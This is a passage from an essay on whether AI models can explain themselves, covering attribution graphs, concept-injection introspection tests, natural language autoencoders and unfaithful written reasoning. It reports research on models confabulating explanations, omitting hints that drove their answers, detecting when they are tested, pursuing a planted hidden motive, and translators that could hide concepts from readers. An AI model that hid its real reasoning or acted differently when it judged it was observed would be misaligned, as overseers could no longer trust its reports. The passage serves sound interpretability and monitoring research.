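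His argument is therefore more convincing about responsibility than about understanding. Interpretation in Davidson's or Lewis's sense requires only one party to understand the other. The linguist can learn what "gavagai" means before the speaker has any idea what she is doing, and Fenoglio accepts that people can understand a model's output within their own practices. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the passenger can know exactly what the sentence means and may be able to predict what the chatbot will write next. But she can't hold the chatbot to its promise, and has to go to the airline for that.

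## Asking a model how it works

A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer. Users can ask a chatbot for one as they would ask a colleague, and it will reply in fluent English, which seems to spare them all the work that Quine's linguist had to do. The account helps them only if it depends on what happened inside the model, and checking that requires a separate record of what happened. Researchers have a fairly good record of how a model computed one small sum.

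### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. If a user asks it to add 36 and 59 and reply in one word, it answers 95 without writing out any steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the model gets this answer.

Single neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute network. Like a sparse autoencoder, it rebuilds the model's activations from a few patterns at a time, drawn from a set of 30 million. Many of these patterns respond to something a person can recognise. To see what a pattern contributed to arithmetic, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the sums that activated the pattern. One pattern responded when one number ended in 6 and the other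 in 9.

The researchers then calculated, for a single prompt, how strongly each active pattern raised or lowered later ones. They dropped the weak links, grouped patterns that had similar roles, and called the resulting diagram an attribution graph. Because the substitute never matches the real model exactly, the graph contains correction terms that nobody can interpret, and it is only a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers tested it by suppressing or swapping patterns in the real model and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

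The graph for 36 + 59 shows two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, with patterns for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a pattern for a sum near 92. The other deals only with last digits, so a 6 and a 9 lead to a pattern for a sum ending in 5. This step works like a memorised addition table, which most people also use for single digits. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The graph shows no step in which the model carries a 1.

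The pattern for 6 plus 9 also appeared in texts that contain no sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, which is the volume number added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped in the pattern for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the pattern plays the same role in the real model as in the graph.

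The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

### What the mismatch proves

The self-explanation was unfaithful because it described a different method from the one that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to do arithmetic because training rewarded it for predicting the next piece of text correctly. Nothing in this training makes the explanation match the calculation, so a model trained this way would probably describe carrying digits whatever method it had used.

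The mismatch between the model's explanation and the traced computation doesn't show that the model was lying, since a liar has to know the true account and withhold it. One sum on one small model also doesn't show that every self-explanation is false. The researchers got satisfying insight from the tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The substitute network may also have missed a third path in which the model does carry the 1, though the model would then be doing the sum by two methods at once.

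The model's explanation is still useful to a pupil who wants to check the sum, because carrying the 1 does give 95. But the question was about what caused the model's answer, and the explanation only justifies it. Maria, the loan applicant, faced the same distinction between cause and justification.

People also fail to report what influenced their behavior. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in their 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both. The solution was to set one cord swinging. Most people solved the puzzle within 45 seconds of seeing the experimenter set a cord in motion, apparently by accident. Under persistent questioning, fewer than a third of them mentioned this hint.

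Another experiment used lists of words, some of which made particular answers to later questions more likely. The participants guessed which words had influenced them, and Nisbett and Wilson asked outsiders to guess too. The outsiders' guesses closely matched the participants' and had no relation to the words' real effects. Both groups seem to have relied on the same everyday theory about what influences people. Claude's story about carrying fits this description too, with a theory that comes from schoolbooks.

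Comparison with outsiders can also test whether people or machines have special access to the causes of their own behaviour. If they do, they should explain it better than a stranger with the same outside evidence.

### Planting a pattern and asking about it

Ordinary conversation is a poor way to test whether a model describes itself accurately. A model's training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so the model can produce convincing descriptions whether or not they are true of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore changed the model's internal state directly and asked it about the change.

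Introspection here means that a system reports its own internal state because of that state, rather than guessing from outside evidence. Lindsey sets four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report; a model that describes itself as a neural network may be right only because its training taught it to write that. The dependence must be internal, which excludes a model that infers it is thinking about bread from the three sentences it has just written about bread. Finally, the model must register something about its state before putting it into words. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about" and then "love" only because the push made that word more likely, without having registered the state first.

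Suppose the word is "bread". The experiment, which Lindsey calls concept injection, then goes like this:

1. The researchers give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it answers.
2. They do the same with many other words and subtract the average. The remainder is a list of numbers, *v*, that roughly stands for bread.
3. In a new conversation, they tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. They ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
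4. During the question and the answer, they add a multiple of *v* to the activations at the chosen layer, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. In the remaining trials they add nothing.

Researchers ask the model whether they have steered it by adding a pattern. A yes is a detection if they have added one and a false alarm if they haven't. Identification means naming the right word. We can't interpret a detection rate without the false alarm rate, because a model that always answers yes would detect every pattern.

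Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best in Lindsey's experiments. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with injection at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the network. A success required the model to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify it. The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials without injection.

Most trials failed, some of them oddly. After an injection of the concept "ocean", the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Strong injections made it produce incoherent text or lose track of what it was. After a strong injection of "vegetables", it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

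These rates make a yes far more informative than a no. Imagine a model that notices one injection in five and never raises a false alarm, in 100 trials of which half contain an injection. It answers yes ten times and is always right. It answers no 90 times, and in 40 of those cases there was an injection. Its denials are therefore wrong 44 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 50 per cent anyone would have guessed beforehand. (Even the clean record needs some caution, because zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.)

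Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. To check whether the model was answering yes as an excuse to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, another prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials. But the results depended heavily on the prompt. When researchers left out the explanation about injected thoughts and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two answers out of 50 suggested introspection.

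The successful answers also contain unverified claims. Opus 4.1 described an injected pattern as standing out unnaturally, or as a light coming on in a dark room. The experiment supports the model's "yes" and the word it gave for the pattern, but not the rest of its answer.

Another experiment in the same study is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's work. The model reads a sentence and has to give the first word that comes to mind, but the researchers fill in its reply with "bread". The model normally calls this an accident when asked whether it meant to say it. If the researchers had added the bread pattern to its activations while it read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect. So the model does seem to consult its earlier activations when it judges what it intended, which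 is a real but narrow kind of access to its own state. The reason it gives is confabulation, an explanation that sounds sincere even though the model has no access to the facts it reports.

### What produces the "yes"

Opus 4.1's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studies models that anyone can download, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. Across 500 words, Gemma detected about 39 per cent of injections at a well-chosen layer and strength, again with no false alarms.

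Macar and colleagues found that detection happens in two stages. In the layers just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of patterns, which they call "evidence carriers", respond to disturbances. Each responds to disturbances in a particular direction, and more strongly as the disturbance grows. Some are related to the injected word, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others normally respond to interjections and abrupt turns in informal writing. Later layers contain a much smaller number of "gates", which push the model towards answering no. If the evidence carriers weaken the gates enough, the model answers yes.

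To test this, the researchers added a pattern but reset the 200 most important gates to the values they have when nothing has been added. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. In the reverse test, they copied the weakened gate values into conversations with no added pattern, and the model reported an injected thought up to 25 per cent of the time.

Naming the word depends mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers. The researchers tested this by starting the model's answer with a sentence saying that it detected a thought, then letting it fill in the word. It named the right word 57.7 per cent of the time, and 46.2 per cent of the time after they had reset the gates, so it could often name a word whose presence it would have denied.

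Gemma could not yet detect injections after the first stage of training, when it had only learned to continue text. It answered yes in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42.3 per cent of trials without one, so a yes was not evidence of an injection.

To find out when this changes, Macar and colleagues used OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. After the second stage, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, it still answered yes more often without an injection than with one. The ability appeared at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. False alarms fell to almost zero, while the model still detected a moderate share of injections.

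OLMo's ability to notice injected patterns seems to depend on training that compares answers. Further training on the preferred answers alone did not produce the ability, and it almost disappeared when Macar and colleagues shuffled which answer in each pair counted as preferred. It remained when they removed any one subject area from the pairs. Nobody set out to teach OLMo this ability, and the researchers do not know why this kind of training produces it.

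Macar and colleagues also got much better results from Gemma by training a single list of numbers and adding it to the activations at one layer in every trial. They trained it on 8,000 examples covering 400 words. On 100 words that were not in the training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the word rose by about 55, still without false alarms. A fixed list of numbers can hardly contain information about words that were not used to train it. Macar and colleagues conclude that it mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already registers, which seems right. The low rates in earlier experiments therefore understate what the models register. However, the researchers trained the list on this same task, and they warn that such methods could also make false self-reports more convincing.

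All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and people now use much stronger ones. The most capable models Lindsey tested did best, which suggests that newer models may do better, but among the weaker Claude models, performance did not closely match general ability.

### Rival explanations

A drunk person can see the room spinning and infer that he is drunk, or he can simply feel drunk. *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) uses this comparison to explain why an injection experiment leaves open whether a model detects the injection directly or infers it. A model injected with the concept "bread" expects text about bread. If the conversation is about something else, the text may seem so odd to the model that it infers someone has tampered with it, much as the drunk person infers his state from the spinning room.

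Lederman and Mahowald tested this and other explanations on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 words. They first checked whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes. It mostly did not change the answers to 20 unrelated questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. They then kept the wording of the original experiment but asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without an injection, but with one it said yes in up to 16 per cent of trials at some layers. That is too often to ignore, though well below the 30 to 60 per cent rate at which it reported injected thoughts of its own.

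To test the spinning-room explanation, Lederman and Mahowald showed the model a transcript of a researcher talking to another model and asked whether that other model had received an injected thought. They were steering the model that read the transcript. If it judged only by how odd the text looked, it should answer yes as often as when asked about itself. It answered yes fairly often, although it had no evidence about the other model, so the oddness of the text must explain part of the effect. But when they injected thoughts into early layers, Qwen reported injected thoughts of its own far more often than it attributed them to the other model, by up to 51 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that models have direct access to their internal states.

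Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in that conclusion. The version about another model needed a longer prompt, so they wrote equally long prompts that presented the transcript as the model's own conversation. Reports from the early layers dropped just as much, so the length of the prompt had produced most of the gap. A shorter prompt about another model left a smaller gap, but the results depended so much on wording that the researchers no longer trust them to settle the question.

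Their other main finding, that the two models often detected an injection without identifying it, has held up better. Qwen named the wrong word 4,733 times, and about three quarters of those answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If a model could inspect the injected pattern, its mistakes should resemble the right answer. Wrong names came after about 12 words of the reply, while correct ones often came much later. When the researchers stopped steering before the reply began, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but named the right word much less often. It appears that continued steering draws the reply towards the injected concept, such as bread, and that the model then names bread because it is already inclined to talk about it. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were in a similar position if they sensed that something had influenced them and then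 guessed what it was.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models can even tell a change in their activations from something odd in the prompt. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama 3.1 70B, which had passed the original test with few false alarms, classified many of these prompts as injected thoughts. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated internal state and no manipulation, it performed near chance and mostly chose the internal state. Gemma 3 27B mostly answered that nothing had happened. The simplest explanation is a general response to anything unusual, whether it is in the prompt or the activations.

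One of Lindsey's results counts against extending this explanation to the Claude models, which Singh and colleagues could not test. The researchers added the pattern for an unrelated word while the model read a sentence. Opus 4.1 could copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it, and could often name the injected word when asked what word it was thinking of, so it kept the text and the injected pattern apart. But each question specified which of the two to retrieve, which is easier than deciding unaided where a disturbance came from.

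A better design avoids yes-or-no questions, so a general tendency to agree can't improve the model's accuracy. In a comment on the blog post *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a researcher describes adding a pattern to one of five sentences and asking the model which one. Larger models were more accurate, and the commenter concludes that the model must have genuine access to its internal states. That goes a little too far, because the model might pick out the altered sentence as unusual without detecting that the cause was internal.

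Together, the experiments make it unlikely that these reports are pure imitation. Something in the network responds to the disturbance, and the model's answer depends on that response. It is still unclear whether the model represents the disturbance as its own.

### Whether to call it introspection

Part of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Detecting an injected thought qualifies easily. They take no position on whether people have a stronger form of introspection, and some philosophers think people don't. For example, someone asked whether she believes it is raining will probably look out of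 the window instead of examining her beliefs.

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can read its own wild prose and correctly conclude that its temperature is high. This satisfies the lightweight definition, because the setting caused the prose and the prose caused the report. But anyone else could have read the same prose and drawn the same conclusion. Song and colleagues therefore build Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with strangers into their definition, requiring a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

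Some apparent successes fail that comparison. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models learned from examples to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could often do as well using only the input words. When they rebuilt one version of the task so that the meaning of the input no longer revealed the label, the models' accuracy fell close to chance. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond to a given input. Lindsey would prefer to call that self-modelling and keep "introspection" for access to a current internal state.

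Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is not enough to show introspection. A language model uses its own activations to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. Everything a model does depends on its activations, so a task that depends on them is little evidence of introspection. For Singh and colleagues, introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that is about the first and can go wrong separately, as when someone gives the right answer but is far too unsure of it. They think behaviour alone cannot establish that such a process exists. Macar and colleagues examined a model's internals and found evidence carriers and gates, but Singh and colleagues reply that such a circuit could be an ordinary detector of unusual input.

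*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* adds a hypothetical case that would be a problem for any of these definitions. A person with "introspective blindsight" can reliably guess what is going on in her own mind but has no feeling of observing it. It is unclear whether she introspects. If introspection requires that feeling, no experiment on a model's reports will settle whether the model introspects.

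The comparison with an outsider is the most useful of these standards for users, because they have to choose between asking the model and finding out another way. Asking takes almost no effort, while tracing the computation behind a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The injection experiments suggest that a model can sometimes notice a disturbance better than an outsider can, but they don't test whether it can explain how it calculated something, which is what users usually want to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no advantage on that question, since a stranger who knew nothing about the model would probably also guess that it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1.

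## Translating a model's internal states into English

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had done an addition by carrying the 1, and researchers had to trace its calculation to find out that this was false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in May 2026, describes a method between asking a model to explain itself and tracing its calculation. A second model, called a natural language autoencoder, reads the first model's activations at one point in a conversation, which are a list of numbers, and writes in English what they seem to contain. The second model doesn't see the conversation, so it has less material for a plausible guess than a chatbot explaining its own answer.

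### Earlier ways of reading activations

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. Without the restriction it could simply copy the input. In the sparse autoencoders that Chalmers considered for his thought log, the restriction is that only a few patterns may be active at once, so an activation *h* becomes a short sum:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

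Each *d* is a fixed pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each *a* is the strength of that pattern in this activation. Training rewards an accurate copy of *h* and penalises using many patterns at once. For a sentence about a rabbit in the snow, the sum might consist mostly of a rabbit pattern and a winter pattern.

The patterns come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a pattern most strongly and writes a label. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can predict when a pattern is active and still describe only something that tends to occur alongside it. People may also find meaning where the network has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the method gives interpretable results even for language models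 whose weights are still random.

Researchers can also train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" They train it on conversations where they already know the answer, for instance because a hidden instruction set the topic. The oracle replies in sentences, but someone has to know what to ask, and the oracle can use the question itself to guess the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. On a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

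A natural language autoencoder also produces sentences, but it needs neither questions nor known answers. It does this by using English as the code.

### The round trip

Both halves of the system start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces a new list of numbers. If *z* is the text and AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's list, training tries to minimise the average squared error:

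L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The double bars mean that we take the difference between the two lists at each position, square it and add up the results. E stands for the average over many activations and texts. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here *h̄* is the average activation. The denominator is the error a reconstructor would make if it ignored the text and always output that average.

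Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and using this average as the guess for either one gives a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first activation and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, its squared errors are 0.08 and 0.20, which average 0.14. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72.

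A score of 72 per cent means that the text accounts for 72 per cent of the variation in the numbers, not that it gets 72 per cent of the model's thoughts right. A fact that changes those numbers only slightly hardly affects the score, even if the model's answer depends on it.

An unprepared copy of the model writes nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they show another model, Claude Opus 4.5, many snippets of text and ask it to guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the guesses. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

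After that, the verbaliser trains on descriptions it writes itself instead of supplied guesses. Training makes a description more likely if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation well from it. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning to rebuild activations from the verbaliser's descriptions. For three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

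### Why readable text may still be false

The loss compares two lists of numbers and does not measure what the text between them means. A verbaliser could therefore score well by writing gibberish that only its reconstructor can decode. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text as their scores rose. The warm start keeps the text readable by teaching the verbaliser to write ordinary prose, and a penalty then discourages word choices far from those it would have made at that point. A length limit stops it from copying out a long conversation in full, though it sometimes quotes whole sentences.

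Whether the text is true also depends heavily on the warm start. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained several versions for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, altering the warm-start guesses each time. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser stopped producing this sentence within 100 steps of the later training, presumably because it took up space and gave the reconstructor no useful information.

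False guesses were harder to get rid of. Zhang and Turner asked Claude to make untrue statements about each snippet, such as that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The resulting system reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, although only 0.7 per cent of its claims about the text were plausible. For the normal system, the figure was 7.6 per cent, down from 21 per cent after its warm start. One likely reason for the similar FVE scores is that the false guesses still quoted the snippet's last word correctly. When Zhang and Turner kept only the final passage of each normal guess, which described the last word, the system still reached 0.67.

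Šekrst and Geld explain how this can happen by dividing a description into a part that identifies an activation and a part that characterises it. Suppose the verbaliser writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second could be false without lowering the score.

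### A planned rhyme

Language models write one word or word fragment at a time, but they may still choose a rhyme in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They translated the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and the translation already mentioned a rabbit several times.

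The researchers then edited the translation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and steered the model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model ended on "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The steering succeeded about half the time. One success was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", but other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

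This is fairly good evidence that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model planned the rhyme, because adding a mouse pattern might make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere in the poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility, and another of their experiments avoids it. They told Opus 4.6 in a hidden instruction that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it, as the user, for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When they edited the translation so that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often, which making the word "penalty" more likely would not explain.

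The reward experiment is fragile, however, and did not seem to work with the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld add that it does not show what kind of state the researchers changed. The state might be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards even numbers, and steering could affect all of these in the same way.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Researchers looked at five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the English translations of the model's internal states mentioned the eventual language long before the reply began and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. The user in the Russian conversation had mentioned vodka, but this does not seem to explain the reply, because the translations referred to Russian before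 the word "vodka" appeared and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne.

The model seemed to give undue weight to the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that its training data contained questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect signs of where an English speaker comes from. The researchers searched the data and found pairs like this.

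This is the most convincing published case because the confirmation came from the training data, which does not depend on the translator. It also shows that a translator can reveal things an oracle can't easily reveal, since nobody would have thought to ask the oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, and an AI agent had to discover it without seeing the training data. The agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had translated activations, but in fewer than 3 per cent when it didn't, even with other tools for looking inside the model. Translating every point of a long conversation is impractical, because the method generates up to about 500 words and word fragments for each activation.

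### How often the translations are wrong

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 translator on ordinary texts and had another model check its claims against the texts. The texts supported 64 per cent of claims about themes, 28 per cent of those about named people, places or things, and 24 per cent of those about details such as quotations. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the translator got the subject right but named a source that the passage never mentions.

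Claims repeated in the translations of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the training objective slightly favours true claims. But the effect was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the translations for themes and repeated claims, and try to confirm what they find by other means. Even claims about themes were wrong about a third of the time.

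These percentages cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. There is no such record for claims that the model is planning a rhyme or hiding something, so their error rate could be higher or lower.

Other researchers have since found the same weakness with details. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took translations for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of these changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. (The test misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher.)

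In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested what a reader could learn from the translations. A language model stood in for a human reader and used them to pick the true description of a conversation from a group in which the others had one or two facts changed. A score of 0 means that the translation added nothing to what the reader could guess from the descriptions alone, and 100 is a perfect result. The reader scored 12 with translations for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 with those for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92 to 100 when it had the conversation itself. In another test, the translations made it much easier to tell which conversation a description was about, so they do convey the gist.

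All these outside tests used small models, and the Opus 4.6 translator is far more accurate than the one Zhang and Turner trained, even though its FVE is lower. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also raised accuracy substantially by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during the last 50 steps of training. Doing this throughout training made the translator's output vague instead. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary translator named two wrong universities, while the one trained this way throughout mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university.

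Bazzani and Mossing also found that translations can contain information that a model can't report when asked. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language from translations of its own activations than from the essay. This advantage may not last as models improve, because Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen3-8B from the essay alone.

### Concepts that have no English word

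A verbaliser has to write in English even if the machine concept it describes has no English name. For example, a language model that a bank uses to assess loans might have an activation pattern that groups together people who are short of money and people who have moved house in the past year, and English has no word for that category.

The verbaliser could still write "short of money or recently moved", because English can describe many things it has no word for. An unfamiliar concept can therefore still be translatable. Translation becomes difficult when a full description would be too long, or when training has given the verbaliser no reason to write one. The verbaliser might then distort the concept by writing "a household under financial strain", or leave it out. It might also hide the concept by writing "a household under strain" for people who are short of money and "a strained household"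 for people who have moved. The reconstructor could learn to use that difference, but a human reader would see only two ways of saying the same thing.

Reconstruction scores cannot rule out a code of this kind. Denamganaï proves that if the verbaliser swaps its texts according to any reversible scheme, and the reconstructor undoes the swap, every such score stays exactly the same. (Davidson's reinterpretation of "Rome" works in a similar way.) Other evidence can distinguish the possibilities:

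| What the translator did with the concept | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Described it accurately | The score survives rewording, and edits to the text change the model's behaviour as an English reader would expect |
| Replaced it with a familiar idea | The score survives rewording, but the text leads to wrong predictions where the two ideas differ, as with a rich applicant who has just moved |
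| Left it out | A simple classifier can detect it in the activations, but nobody can recover it from the text |
| Hid it in a code | The score drops when someone rewords the text or when an independently trained reconstructor reads it |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in the Claude translators. When they paraphrased the text, shuffled its points or translated it into French, the FVE fell only slightly. This makes a code based on word choice unlikely, but a code based on false statements could survive these changes, because paraphrasing a false statement preserves its meaning.

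Dingeto found such private codes in small artificial systems where every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser made false statements that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored the false statements but still used the true ones. Denamganaï tried a similar swap on publicly released translators and found no sign of a private code for Qwen2.5-7B, but Gemma-3-12B's own reconstructor worked somewhat better on its translations than an outside one did. By contrast, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that translations reflect word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". One would expect this if the words keep roughly their usual relations to one another.

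The clearest evidence that translations omit information comes from Denamganaï, who gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without the hint to find out whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the translations never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little about its role. The limits of English can't explain this omission, because "the hint caused this answer" is a plain English sentence. A gap between the activations and the text therefore doesn't by itself show that a concept is untranslatable. Researchers would have to find a gap that remained after they had allowed longer texts and improved the training, and none of these studies has done so.

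Sparse autoencoders could help with the search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the patterns that sparse autoencoders find support the claims in a translation, and they mostly did. It would be more useful here to start instead from patterns that nobody has managed to label, and test whether a reader can tell from the translation when those patterns are active.

Distortion is the hardest to detect because a distorted translation can look right in every ordinary case. This matters for models that can detect when they are being tested. Anthropic's translations suggested that Opus 4.6 detected a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular programming test, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Making the test questions more realistic tended to lower the figure. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only responds to artificial wording or exam-like formatting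 would produce the same results. Researchers would need cases where the two explanations predict different results, such as a genuine request worded like an exam question.

For most users, a translation is useful if it helps them predict what the system will do. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study that compared several ways of reading activations, including this one. None was better than the conversation alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If Maria's bank used a language model and she wanted to know whether paying off her credit card would get her the loan, she would probably learn no more from a translation of its activations than from her own application.

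## What people learn from a model's written reasoning

Few users will ever see a translation of a model's activations, but many see its written reasoning, either in full or as a summary. Reading it doesn't guarantee that they will learn how the model reached its answer. Written reasoning still looks more trustworthy than the explanation about carrying the 1 that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave after doing a sum, because it comes before the answer and helps to produce it. Models usually answer hard questions more accurately when they write out their reasoning first.

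### Hints that models leave out

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful. In 2023, researchers planted hints in questions, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. Models often changed their answer to match the hint but wrote reasoning that never mentioned it. Other researchers altered the reasoning itself and also found signs of unfaithfulness, especially in larger models. By 2025, researchers had found that models trained to reason at length also left hints unmentioned.

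Du and colleagues repeated the hint experiment with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 100 personal anecdotes in which most readers had thought the writer was in the wrong. The model sided with the writer 37 per cent of the time without a hint, and 95 per cent of the time when the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong. At least one reasoning step clearly changed how likely the model was to reach its verdict in 58 per cent of the answers without a hint, compared with 15 per cent of the answers with one. So in most of the hinted cases, the verdict was more or less settled before the reasoning began.

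Developers, Pachocki among them, reported in 2026 that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what their models are doing.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

The hint experiments compare a model's text with its behaviour and involve no human readers. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested readers in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They argued that anyone who understands a piece of reasoning should be able to tell which earlier sentences a later sentence depends on.

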